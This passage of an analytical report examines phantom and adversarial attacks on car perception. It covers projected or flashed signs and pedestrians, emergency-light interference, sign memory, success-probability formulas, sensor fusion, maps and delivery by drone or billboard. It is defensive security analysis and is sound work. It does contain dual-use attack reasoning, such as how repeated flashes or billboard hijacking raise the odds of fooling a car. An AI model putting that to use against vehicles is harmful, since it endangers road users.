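The simplest response to split-second phantoms would be to make the car wait longer before accepting a detection. Waiting t seconds longer adds v × t metres to the stopping distance, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. In an emergency, this extra distance matters more than Moiseev's comparison suggests, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance.

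Suppose a car travelling at speed v has just enough distance to stop when a pedestrian steps out. If it starts braking t seconds late, with deceleration a, it hits the pedestrian at √(2avt), or at its full speed if it reaches them before braking begins. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared.

| Extra waiting time | Extra distance at 50 km/h | Impact speed | Extra distance at 105 km/h (65 mph) | Impact speed |
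|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 17 km/h | 2.9 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 3.5 m | 27 km/h | 7.3 m | 39 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 38 km/h | 14.6 m | 55 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h | 29.2 m | 78 km/h |

In the worst case, taking time to confirm a detection delays braking. But if the camera detects a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead, the system can spend half a second confirming it without braking any later, because it would have waited for the gap to shrink anyway. Most real stop signs also come into view well before the car has to slow down.

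Simulations in *SlowPerception* (2024) support this distinction, although the delays came from attacks that slow the car's software, not from a deliberate wait. The scenarios were a lane change and an approach to a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Two earlier attacks, which added about 0.3 seconds of delay, caused no collisions or missed stops. The paper's own attack added delays measured in seconds and succeeded in 97% of cases on average. A few extra tenths of a second therefore seem tolerable for a stop sign, but neither scenario tested someone stepping out at close range.

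A designer could reasonably set a longer confirmation time for signs than for pedestrians. A one-second rule for signs would reject the half-second stop sign in the advertisement. An attacker could show the sign for longer, but this would give the driver more time to notice it. The rule would not help against a brief phantom pedestrian, because waiting that long to react to a possible pedestrian is too dangerous.

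Even for signs, a strict rule can reject real ones, because detectors do not always keep detecting them. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test vehicle approaching a real stop sign while several models estimated the probability that it was there. Their average confidence was high and steady from about 28 metres to 12 metres, but closer in it collapsed, and none of them detected the sign. The human driver had slowed to about 5 mph. A system that required unbroken detection up to the sign would have failed to stop. One that accepts a sign early and tolerates later gaps would handle this case, but it would also be easier to fool with a sign that appears briefly.

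### Flashing lights that interrupt detection

Emergency lights can cause the opposite timing failure, in which a real vehicle stays in front of the camera but the detector repeatedly stops detecting it. Feldman and colleagues studied this because of 16 documented incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including the Tesla Model 3, to record cars fitted with flashing lights, then ran four widely used object detectors on the footage.

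In one 30-second recording from the Tesla's camera, the lights on a white Honda Civic were off for the first half and on for the second. While the lights were off, the detectors reported a car with confidence above 0.9. Once the lights were on, three detectors' scores fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In two frames from a longer recording, the detector SSD scored the same car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

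The researchers attribute the drops to lens flare, which changes the car's colours in the image. To test whether the flashing was responsible, they measured blue emergency lights with a light sensor. The flashing had a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, and so did the confidence scores of all four detectors. Neither peak appeared when the lights were off. This is strong evidence that the flashing caused the fluctuations.

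In tests of 14 flashing patterns, blue lights had little effect on the detector Faster R-CNN, but with blue and red lights, 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. Scores fell mainly in the dark. In a separate test, the lowest-scoring frame got 0.59 in the dark and 0.95 in bright daylight. Slower shutter speeds made the scores less stable, but raising the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference. At 24 frames a second, a 1.3-hertz cycle already spans about 18 frames, so a faster camera only records more frames of the same drop.

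Feldman and colleagues added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN and found that none of them made up for the lost detections. Trackers of this kind usually keep a record of a missing object so that they can identify it when it returns, but they report its position only when the detector finds it again. A carmaker could program a tracker to keep reporting the vehicle during the gap. The test used one recording and one detector, so it does not rule out that remedy.

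A longer confirmation time would make this failure worse. If a light flashes 1.3 times a second and hides the vehicle for a fifth of each cycle, the longest unbroken run of detections is about 0.6 seconds. A system that required one second of unbroken detection would reject the stop sign shown for half a second, but it would never accept the parked fire engine.

The study does not establish that flare caused the Tesla crashes. The researchers used Tesla's camera but not its detector, and they had no access to the crash footage. They note that driver distraction had already emerged as a primary cause and that the radar's failure to detect the vehicles also needs explaining. An NHTSA spokesperson acknowledged in WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System* that some driver-assistance systems had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in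 certain circumstances.

Feldman and colleagues also built a software remedy, Caracetamol, which removes flare from each frame and passes the result to a detector retrained on images with added emergency lights. The original detector still runs alongside it, so the system keeps its existing detections. On videos of real emergency vehicles, the filter and retraining raised the YOLOv3 detector's average confidence from 0.50 to 0.71. The share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. Caracetamol would therefore help a car that acts on moderate scores, but if the car required high scores, the retrained detector alone would do worse than the original.

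## How the car remembers a sign that has vanished

A stop sign that appears for half a second in an advertisement is usually gone before the car has finished stopping for it. The attack therefore depends on the car retaining the sign after the image disappears. Object tracking retains it only briefly, typically for two seconds or less. Sign memory can retain it for much longer, because it keeps a detected sign active until the car passes the sign's position.

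### Tracking forgets within seconds

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two settings that control a typical tracker. The tracker accepts a new object once the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops the object once it has been missing for R frames. The paper suggests 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists lower values of R for some systems, with 6 frames (0.2 seconds at the same frame rate) in Baidu's Apollo driving software, 5 frames (0.17 seconds) in the open-source Autoware and 40 frames (1.3 seconds) in a research tracker.

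Even this short memory makes it hard to hide an object. With R at 60, the attacker must defeat the detector in 60 consecutive frames. An attack with an independent 98% chance of success in each frame would have only about a 30% chance of succeeding in every frame of a given run of 60.

The 2023 study found the same obstacle in a simulator. The researchers took printed patterns that earlier papers had designed to hide stop signs, filmed them on a real road to measure how often detectors missed the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car. The five attacks fooled the detectors about 45% of the time on average, but none made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best at long range, before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between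 15 and 20 metres from the sign, so the tracker never lost it.

Tracking has the opposite effect on false objects, because it prolongs a brief error. Jia and colleagues used an optimised patch to shift the detector's box around a real vehicle slightly to one side. The tracker registered the shift as movement and kept projecting that movement after the detector had recovered. In tests on 20 driving clips, three consecutive frames of interference (a tenth of a second) were nearly always enough to cause this error, and the false track could then last for R frames. The tests used a patch rather than a phantom, but a tracker that had started following a phantom pedestrian would keep it for a similar time.

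A tracker can't safely remember a pedestrian for long after losing sight of them, since the person may have walked away, but a road sign stays where it is. A sign also tends to leave the camera's view just when the car needs it, because it stands at the roadside or a truck blocks it. In the road test in the previous section, several detectors lost a real stop sign at close range. A car that stores the sign's type and position can still stop at the right place.

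### The test on four production cars

Wang and colleagues discovered sign memory during their study of commercial sign recognition, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They showed a sign to each of four recent production cars for 1 or 3 seconds while the car stood still, then hid it and waited 20 to 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

A 20-second wait is long enough to rule out ordinary tracking. Wang and colleagues concluded that these cars store a sign's type and location until they have finished responding to it. The stationary test is better evidence for storing the type than the location. A parked car cannot pass the sign, so the wait alone does not distinguish a memory tied to position from one that lasts several minutes. The fourth car may have no sign memory, or it may store signs only under conditions the test did not meet.

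Sign memory is also a source of error for researchers. A car that remembers a sign from one run may display it on the next, even if the attack fails that time. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended moving the car away from the site between runs and checking that its memory had cleared.

### Why one success is enough for a false sign

Suppose an attacker alters a real stop sign to hide it from an approaching car. The detector finds the sign in every frame until the car is halfway there, then misses it in every frame after that. A frame-by-frame score would count the attack as successful 50% of the time. But the car stored the sign during the first half of the approach and will still stop for it, so the attack fails.

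Now suppose the attacker puts up a false sign that the detector ignores in the far half and always accepts in the near half. The frame-by-frame score is again 50%, but this attack succeeds completely because the car needs to accept the sign only once.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Each gives the probability that an attack succeeds against the whole sign-recognition system. The symbols are:

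- d, the distance over which the car could detect the sign, in metres
- v, the car's speed, in metres a second
- t, the shortest time in which the car can detect a sign and store it, in seconds
- n, the number of equal segments into which the approach is divided
- f_i, the attack's success rate against the detector in segment i, from 0 to 1

The car travels vt metres in the time it needs to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign over the whole approach, or d/(nvt) in each of the n segments. The approach is divided into segments because an attack's success rate usually changes with distance.

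A hiding attack must succeed at every chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting through segment i is f_i multiplied by itself d/(nvt) times. Multiplying the results for all the segments, which the symbol ∏ denotes, gives:

SysHA = ∏ (f_i)^(d/(nvt))

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance. Its failure rate at each chance in segment i is 1 − f_i, so the same multiplication gives the probability of failing throughout. Subtracting that from 1 gives:

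SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

A car approaching over 30 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) covers 6.7 metres in half a second. With t at 0.5 seconds, it has about 4.47 chances to store the sign. If the success rate is 0.2 in every segment, the number of segments makes no difference. The appearing attack then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^4.47, or about 63%, and the hiding attack with probability 0.2^4.47, or about 0.07%.

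| Success rate against the detector | Appearing attack | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 63% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 79% |

For an even chance of success under these conditions, an appearing attack needs to fool the detector about 14% of the time and a hiding attack about 86%.

If the appearing and hiding attacks have equal success rates and the approach contains more than one chance, the appearing attack has the advantage unless the rate is 0 or 1 throughout. The geometric mean of the rates f_i is at most their average, and raising a fraction to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so SysHA is at most the average rate. The same argument applied to the failure rates shows that SysAA is at least the average rate.

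The size of the advantage depends on t, which outsiders can only estimate. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, the example gives 39% for the appearing attack and 2.7% for the hiding attack.

It also depends on the chances being independent. A picture that fools the detector at 25 metres will often fool it again at 20. If every chance had the same outcome as the first, both attacks in the example would succeed 20% of the time. Real success rates probably lie between 20% and the formulas' results.

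The rates f_i are also hard to apply because researchers usually measure them per frame, while t covers many frames. At 30 frames a second, half a second contains 15 frames. If a car had to detect a false sign in all 15 before storing it, a car whose detector was fooled in a random 20% of frames would almost never store one. The formulas work better when detections come in long runs, or when f_i measures success over intervals of length t.

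Wang and colleagues used the formulas to rescore earlier attacks. For hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector, the average success rate fell from about 56% to about 7%. Some design improvements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about one. In comparisons of hiding and appearing attacks from the same earlier paper, hiding could look easier under the old scores but was much harder under the new ones.

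### Hiding attacks on the production cars

Wang and colleagues also tested hiding attacks on the four cars. They chose three published methods, the only ones whose creators had shown in physical tests that a pattern designed on one model could hide a sign from another. They generated patterns using two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph in daylight. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign.

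Only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded, both with a stop sign and the same car. One of the three methods had fooled a commercial system, according to its creators, but the method failed on the other cars and signs.

Sign memory explains part of this result. If t is half a second, a 30-metre approach gives the car about 27 chances to store the sign at 5 mph, compared with 4.47 at 30 mph. A pattern with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time would hide it for the whole approach 62% of the time at 30 mph, but only 6% of the time at 5 mph. The slow test therefore made it hard for a pattern to fool any car with sign memory.

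But memory cannot explain all the results, and Wang and colleagues call it only a possible major factor. The car on which two attacks succeeded was one of the three that remembered signs, and every attack failed on the car that showed no memory. The patterns probably failed on that car because its detector differed too much from the research models.

These results do not show that phantoms would fail on the same cars. The researchers ran no appearing attacks on them, and sign memory makes those attacks easier, although it makes hiding attacks harder. A phantom is also an ordinary picture of a sign, so it needs no pattern that carries over between models. In most of the 30 combinations, the car recognised a real sign even though the pattern covered part of it. That tolerance helps with dirty or faded signs, but it might also cause the car to recognise an imperfect projection as a sign.

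### False signs on production cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues later tested appearing attacks on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used an image generator to design pictures that a detector would label as a particular sign but that looked to people like graffiti or a logo. They tried a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" sign on cars from two leading brands. They placed the pictures ahead of the car or off to the side, drove past ten times in each scenario, and cleared the car's sign memory between runs. An observer in the back seat saw the false sign appear on the car's display in 97% of runs.

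The contrast with 2 successes in 30 is weak evidence that appearing attacks are easier, because the two studies used different methods to make the patterns and probably different cars. Ma and colleagues also recorded only what the cars displayed, not whether they braked.

Unlike split-second phantoms, their pictures were optimised to fool a detector without looking like a sign to people, and they stayed in place throughout the approach, which is the situation SysAA describes.

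SysAA can also overstate the effect of a false sign, because it counts a detection just before the sign the same as one 30 metres away. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues found that their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while signs made by earlier methods never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In physical tests, the detector recognised their sign from as far as 30 metres, but one of the earlier signs only from about 15 metres. A car that detects a false stop sign too late may pass it without stopping, even if it has stored the sign.

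### What a single flash leaves of the formula

SysAA does not fully apply to a phantom that appears once, because the car cannot detect the sign during most of the approach. If the phantom is visible for s seconds, the car has s/t chances to store it, regardless of the length of the approach. With t at 0.5 seconds, a half-second flash gives one chance, and the probability of success in the example falls from 63% to 20%, the success rate against the detector.

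The 20% figure is only illustrative. A clear picture of a stop sign at close range may do much better, as the Tesla's perfect score for longer flashes suggests. But if the flash is shorter than t, even a good picture won't be detected for long enough for the car to store the sign.

Repeating the flash restores some of the advantage. If each flash independently has a 20% chance of success, four flashes have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of at least one success. After a success, the car keeps the sign in memory through the gaps between flashes.

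Memory also prolongs the effect of a successful flash. At 30 mph, a car takes about 2.2 seconds to cover 30 metres. If the car acted only on what its camera currently detected, the false sign would have to stay visible for much of that time to make it stop. A car that remembers signs could store the false one at the start of the approach and still stop at the end, after the image had disappeared.

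No one has shown that the three cars would store a sign flashed for only half a second. Wang and colleagues displayed their signs for at least one second, so they could conclude only that t, the minimum display time needed, was at most one second. If t were 0.8 seconds, the cars would not store a half-second phantom. They also did not test a projected sign on any of the cars.

The best evidence that a single flash can have a lasting effect comes from the Tesla that stopped for the advertisement. Nassi and colleagues reported that Autopilot began to stop the car immediately after it identified the stop sign, which appeared for half a second. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can stop within half a second only if it is travelling at about 14 km/h or less. If the Tesla was moving faster than that, it must have kept braking after the sign disappeared.

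That does not prove the Tesla had sign memory. A tracker with a two-second limit could have kept the sign long enough for the car to stop from low speed, or the software might have been designed to finish any stop it began. Repeating the stationary test with a half-second sign and a one-minute wait would distinguish sign memory from both explanations.

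## What happens when the camera and other sensors disagree

The Tesla Model X in the phantom experiments had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which might be expected to detect that a phantom has no depth. Nassi and colleagues anticipated this objection in *Demo* and answered that the car had resolved the disagreement between its sensors by treating the phantom as real. But the objection is much stronger for obstacles than for signs, and their tests answer only part of it.

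### Empty road and solid billboards

If the camera detects a pedestrian where the road is empty, a lidar's laser pulses pass through the space where the body should be and hit the road behind it, which is positive evidence that nobody is there. If the pulses were 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, about 30 would hit a standing adult at 50 metres, but only about two would at 200 metres. Lidar can therefore rule out a nearby pedestrian much more firmly than a distant one.

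Radar gives weaker evidence about people than about vehicles. Tesla wrote in its 2016 blog post *Upgrading Autopilot* that metal looks like a mirror to radar, people look partially translucent, and wood or painted plastic is almost as transparent as glass. A missing radar echo is therefore a good reason to doubt that a truck detected by the camera is real, but a poor reason to doubt a pedestrian. Ultrasonic sensors add little at a distance. Carmakers use them mainly for parking and other low-speed manoeuvres, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*.

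Even lidar data are harder to interpret when the picture of a person is on something solid. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* relays an account by John McDermid, a professor at York who advises the government on autonomous vehicles. He said that a driverless car had made an emergency stop for life-size actors in a film advertisement on the side of a bus. A distance sensor would have detected a solid object, and only its flat shape would have distinguished it from a group of people. The account is weak evidence about sensor conflict because it omits the date and the car's sensors. The headline attributes the stop to Waymo, but according to the article, McDermid did not name the company.

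Distance measurements are even less useful for checking signs, because no depth sensor in ordinary use can read a sign shown on a screen, and a billboard is a solid object whatever it displays. The printed advertisements in *bAdvertisement* are solid objects too. A depth sensor would detect a real surface exactly where the camera had located the sign.

Lidar can still help indirectly. A real stop sign is an octagonal plate, usually on a post, with a reflective coating that returns laser light strongly. A stop sign shown in the corner of a large screen has neither the separate outline nor the coating. A carmaker could program the car to check for both, but a car with lidar does not necessarily make this check or act on it.

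The Waymo cars that stopped for a stop sign on a T-shirt had lidar. Carscoops describes a repeat of the trick from the pavement, to test whether the cars had stopped only because the wearer seemed to be stepping into traffic. The cars stopped again, but at night they did so only some of the time, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign. This is an imperfect test of a false sign because a person was present, but it shows that lidar doesn't prevent every unnecessary stop of this kind.

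### What the Tesla tests imply

Only some of the Tesla tests put the sensors in conflict. When the car slowed for a pedestrian projected onto the road, the camera had detected a person but the radar had nothing solid to detect. In the advertisement test, the stop sign appeared on a 42-inch television standing in the middle of the road. The test of display times also used a solid screen, 2 metres in front of the car. Because both screens were solid objects, the radar and ultrasonic readings need not have conflicted with the camera's detection of a sign. *Demo* presents the stop-sign result as a case in which the car resolved a disagreement between sensors, but the sensors may not have disagreed.

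A picture on Nassi and colleagues' project page shows a projected car that a Tesla identified as real. This is more telling than a projected pedestrian would be. Radar detects metal vehicles well, so the missing echo should have made the car easier to reject. The page does not mention braking, though, and a system may display an object that it would not brake for.

The researchers inferred from the car's behaviour that Tesla "probably" had a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car accepted an object from the camera even when radar and ultrasonic sensors had not detected it. Tesla told them that Autopilot is for fully attentive drivers, according to a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted. The reported reply did not include an explanation of how the car combined its sensors.

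The same behaviour could have arisen even if the software was not designed to favour the camera. Many car radars of that period filtered out echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, parked cars and signposts produce them constantly. If the Tesla's radar did this, it would often have missed a real pedestrian who was standing still, so the software could not have treated a missing echo as a sign that a pedestrian was fake.

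Tesla's earlier statements offer some indirect support for the researchers' view. In the 2016 post, the company announced that radar could serve as a primary control sensor without the camera confirming what it had detected. Tesla was therefore willing to let one sensor trigger braking alone, although that sensor was radar, not the camera. The company also noted that this policy could cause false alarms, because the concave bottom of a discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle to radar. Gizmodo Australia reports that Tesla considered false alarms the main problem in using radar to stop the car.

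### The cost of requiring agreement

Suppose a camera misses 2% of real pedestrians and a second sensor misses 10%. In harmless scenes, the camera falsely detects a pedestrian once in 1,000 and the second sensor once in 100. Suppose also that a phantom fools the camera 90% of the time and has no effect on the second sensor. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the choice of rule has these results:

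| The car brakes if a pedestrian is detected by | Real pedestrians missed, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 100,000 harmless scenes | Phantoms accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera alone | 20 | 100 | 900 |
| The second sensor alone | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Either sensor | 2 | 1,099 | 901 |
| Both sensors | 118 | 1 | 9 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms and phantoms, but the system then misses a pedestrian whenever either sensor does. With miss rates of 2% and 10%, the combined rate is 2% + 10% − 0.2% = 11.8%, where the 0.2% is subtracted because the sum counts twice the pedestrians that both sensors miss. Accepting a detection from either sensor misses the fewest pedestrians but gives no protection against phantoms.

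In practice, the two sensors' errors are seldom independent. A pedestrian who is far away or partly hidden is hard for both to detect. Compared with independent errors, this overlap raises the number of misses under the "either" rule and lowers it under the "both" rule, but it doesn't change the direction of the trade-off.

A car's software can weigh each sensor's result by how reliable that sensor is, for example by using Bayes' rule to update the odds that a person is present. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 based on the camera, and the second sensor then detects nothing. That sensor misses 10% of real pedestrians and detects nothing in 99% of harmless scenes, so its result multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The odds fall to about 10 to 1, a 91% chance that someone is there, so the car should still brake.

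If the second sensor were a lidar that missed only one pedestrian in 1,000, and it detected nothing, the odds that the pedestrian was real would fall to 0.1 to 1, a 9% chance. Braking would still be right, because hitting a pedestrian is surely more than ten times as bad as stopping for nothing. A second, independent scan that also detected nothing would reduce the chance to about one in 10,000, though the real drop would be smaller because successive scans are not fully independent. The car could slow gently while it collected more evidence, which would fit the Tesla's mild response to the projected pedestrian.

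### Miller and Nassi on lidar

Charlie Miller and Ben Nassi disagreed about this trade-off in the WIRED article. Miller was then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. He said that changing the picture on a billboard does not affect lidar, which measures distance and velocity, and that the attacks would therefore have failed on most truly autonomous cars. Nassi replied that a system that ignored every object its other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents. "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price," he said. Miller answered that autonomous vehicles with lidar had solved the problem.

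Miller's argument is stronger for a pedestrian projected onto an empty road. At moderate range, lidar can confirm that the space is clear, so a car can reject the phantom without ignoring many real people. Nassi is right about cars that have only a camera and the kind of radar Tesla described, because that radar can easily miss a person.

Miller's billboard example is weaker. He was right that a new picture leaves the lidar data unchanged, but for the same reason lidar cannot distinguish a picture of a stop sign from one of a hamburger. To reject the sign, the car would need to examine its outline, reflectivity or location. Nassi's warning applies differently here, because a rule that required a depth sensor to confirm the meaning of every sign would stop the car from reading signs at all.

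The Ben-Gurion researchers tested no vehicle with lidar. Miller spoke from experience with systems at Cruise and Uber, but the article cites no phantom test on those systems. The researchers have also suggested that vehicles with lidar rely on the camera to avoid missing pedestrians, but testing a Tesla without lidar could not show this.

Agreement between sensors does not prove that an object is real. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes coordinated false signals to a camera and a lidar, aimed at systems that rely on the two when they agree. Attacks can also hide a real object from several sensors at once. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* reports that, in tests on a real autonomous vehicle, two small objects kept a real vehicle hidden from a system using lidar, camera and radar. A phantom aimed at a camera alone requires only an ordinary picture, so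 sensor fusion can make an attack considerably harder even if it cannot rule one out.

### Maps and temporary signs

A map can show whether a sign belongs where the camera has found it, which a depth sensor cannot do. Maps are little help with pedestrians and other obstacles, but one would have shown that the projected 90 km/h limit was false. Some driverless services already have the necessary maps. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, published in 2021, notes that Waymo and Cruise drove only on streets they had already mapped with high-resolution laser scans.

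But roads change after the map is made. Road crews put up temporary speed limits, and authorities install new stop signs. Suppose that 1% of the stop signs a car meets are missing from its map and that one in a million is a phantom. A car that ignored every unmapped stop sign would ignore about 10,000 real ones for each phantom it rejected.

Roadworks are difficult even for cars with detailed maps. Heise online's *Wrong-way driver* describes a 2024 incident in Phoenix in which roadworks signs confused a Waymo car, which drove on the wrong side of the road and ran a red light. Futurism describes a video of another Waymo car that jerked to a stop and did not turn left while a construction worker gave hand signals and held a stop sign. The cause is unclear, but no map would have included the worker's sign.

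A better rule would treat the map as evidence and consider the harm a mistake could cause. A car could accept an unmapped reduction in the speed limit but require confirmation before accepting an increase. That would stop a phantom from raising the limit and still let the car obey lower limits at roadworks, though a false low limit could make it slow down on a motorway. The car could also require more evidence for a stop sign far from any junction. If the map recorded billboard positions, the car could treat any sign that appeared on one as suspect.

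Tesla planned to use location to filter out false radar alarms. According to Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes*, if the radar detected an apparent danger but the driver passed it without concern, the car would report that spot to the rest of the fleet as harmless. This works for a fixed metal object that repeatedly causes false alarms. It would do little against a phantom at a new location, and a real hazard might later appear at a spot marked harmless.

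### Messages from vehicles and roadside equipment

Cars could also check what their cameras detect against radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues argued that phantom attacks exploit the lack of such systems, which leaves a car unable to verify detections with a third party. Nassi called this lack a "validation gap", according to ITS International's *'Phantom' menace endangers AV passengers, says study*. The researchers expected vehicle communication to reduce the opportunities for an attack but not eliminate them.

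The most promising use of transmitters is to confirm road signs. A road authority could install one near a junction to broadcast the signs in force there, and road crews could carry a portable one. A car could then treat a stop sign as suspect if it received no matching message, but only on roads where transmitters covered nearly every real sign.

Reports from other cars are a less reliable check. A nearby car with a similar camera might detect the same phantom and confirm it as real. A car that arrived a second later would find nothing, but its report would come too late for the driver in front. A fooled car could also broadcast the false detection, causing vehicles that never had the phantom in view to react to it. Most pedestrians carry no suitable transmitter, so a car could not dismiss a detected person as a phantom just because it received no message from them.

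Messages sent between vehicles need protection. Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues (2021) explain that American systems use digital signatures to authenticate them. A signature can show that an authorised device sent a message, but not that the device's camera was right. The researchers also demonstrated that selective radio jamming can make signature checks fail, and that the receiver cannot tell whether a vehicle forging its signatures caused the failures. A car therefore needs a safe way to proceed when messages are missing or fail these checks.

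### Sensors in current cars

Tesla has removed the conflict from its newer cars by removing the other sensors. Its website used to list a radar with a range of 160 metres and 12 ultrasonic sensors, as InsideEVs notes. On its support page, Tesla gives the years in which it dropped radar and explains that in most regions these cars now rely on its camera-based system. The company's notices date the changes as follows:

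| Models | Radar removed from new cars | Ultrasonic sensors removed from new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3 and Model Y | From May 2021 | From October 2022 |
| Model S and Model X | From mid-February 2022 | Planned for 2023 |

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that Tesla also began disabling radar in cars already on the road. Some cars of the type used in the phantom tests may therefore still have a radar that their software no longer uses. Former employees, safety officials and others told the newspaper that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla stopped using radar, but these are recollections, not a controlled comparison.

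Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the decision by arguing that ambiguity between conflicting sensors increases risk. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), an openly critical article, quotes a post in which he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" In 2021, however, he told the article's author that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. The article points out that Waymo now uses six high-definition radars.

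Musk has a point about poor sensors, since in the worked example a car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian has about 11 times as many false alarms as one that uses only the camera. But removing the second sensor also raises the number of missed pedestrians from 2 to 20 per 1,000, and it barely reduces the number of phantoms that fool the car, from 901 to 900 per 1,000. Without radar, Tesla can also no longer respond to phantoms by giving radar more weight in its software. Any remedy has to come from the camera images, a map or messages from outside the car.

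Waymo has made the opposite choice: its cars combine cameras for high-resolution colour, lidar for a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings and radar for direct measurements of speed, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, a French trade report from August 2026. In the same report, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Dolgov and Musk both have a commercial interest in their positions.

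Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, reports that most other manufacturers also combine several kinds of sensor, but adds that neither approach yet handles unusual situations reliably. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of distorted pictures that look like solid objects from a particular viewpoint, notes that lidar or radar can check an object's geometry but require additional equipment, calibration and computing.

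The claim that other sensors do not overrule the camera is true of current Teslas for a simpler reason than in 2020, because they now rely on cameras alone. In cars that combine a camera with radar, whether the radar overrules the camera depends on how well it detects the object and how the manufacturer programmed the car to handle disagreement. Cars with lidar should be able to reject a phantom on open road much more easily, but the Ben-Gurion experiments did not measure how often a phantom would fool them.

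## Delivering phantoms by projector, drone and billboard

The Ben-Gurion researchers have tried putting phantoms in front of cars with a projector on the ground, a projector on a drone, a television and a printed advertisement. They call these attacks remote, and this is one of their main reasons for taking them more seriously than earlier attacks on car cameras. But "remote" covers several situations that carry very different risks for the attacker.

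### What "remote" means

An attack can be called remote if the attacker never touches the car, if nobody has to be at the scene, or if the attacker controls the image over a network.

Putting stickers on a road sign already lets an attacker avoid contact with the car, but a phantom attack would have a real advantage if it also let the attacker stay away from the road. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody had yet encountered earlier kinds of attack outside research because they exposed the attacker's identity. That may be part of the reason, but anyone willing to stand beside a road also has much simpler ways to endanger drivers.

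None of the delivery methods that the researchers tested involves contact with the car. They differ in whether someone must be at the scene and whether the attacker needs access to a network:

| Delivery method | Someone at the scene | Network access | Commercial systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector on the ground | Yes, to set it up | Not needed | Mobileye 630 PRO and Tesla Model X |
| Projector on a drone | A pilot within radio range | Not needed | Mobileye 630 PRO |
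| Digital billboard | No | Needed to change the picture | Both, but without a network break-in |
| Printed advertisement | No | Needed only before printing | Mobileye 630 PRO, but without a network break-in |

The drone method is the hardest to classify as remote or on-site. Nassi and colleagues say that the attacker need not be on site because the drone can be deployed remotely. In their test on a city street, an operator positioned a DJI Matrice 600, a large six-rotor drone, to project a sign within the Mobileye's view. A pilot can do this from some distance, but the drone has to hover near the road, where people can see and hear it. No one has tested the drone method on a Tesla. The researchers projected their phantom pedestrian from the ground because local rules prohibited drones near roads and highways.

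Nassi and colleagues say on their project page that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. That would pay for a small projector, but the Matrice 600 drone alone sold for several thousand dollars. An attacker who hijacks a billboard needs no equipment at the roadside but must be able to break into the billboard. The researchers' claim that phantom attacks need no special expertise is therefore fair for making the image, but much less so for hacking a billboard to display it.

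The delivery method also affects who the victims are. The drone study covers attackers who want to harm a particular car and those who want to disrupt traffic across an area. Someone watching the road can wait for one car and project a sign as it arrives. A billboard shows the same picture to every driver in view, and an attacker controlling it over a network may not know which cars are passing. Billboards are therefore better suited to the extortion, terrorism and mischief that the team suggested as motives in the WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University.

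### A stop sign in a McDonald's advertisement

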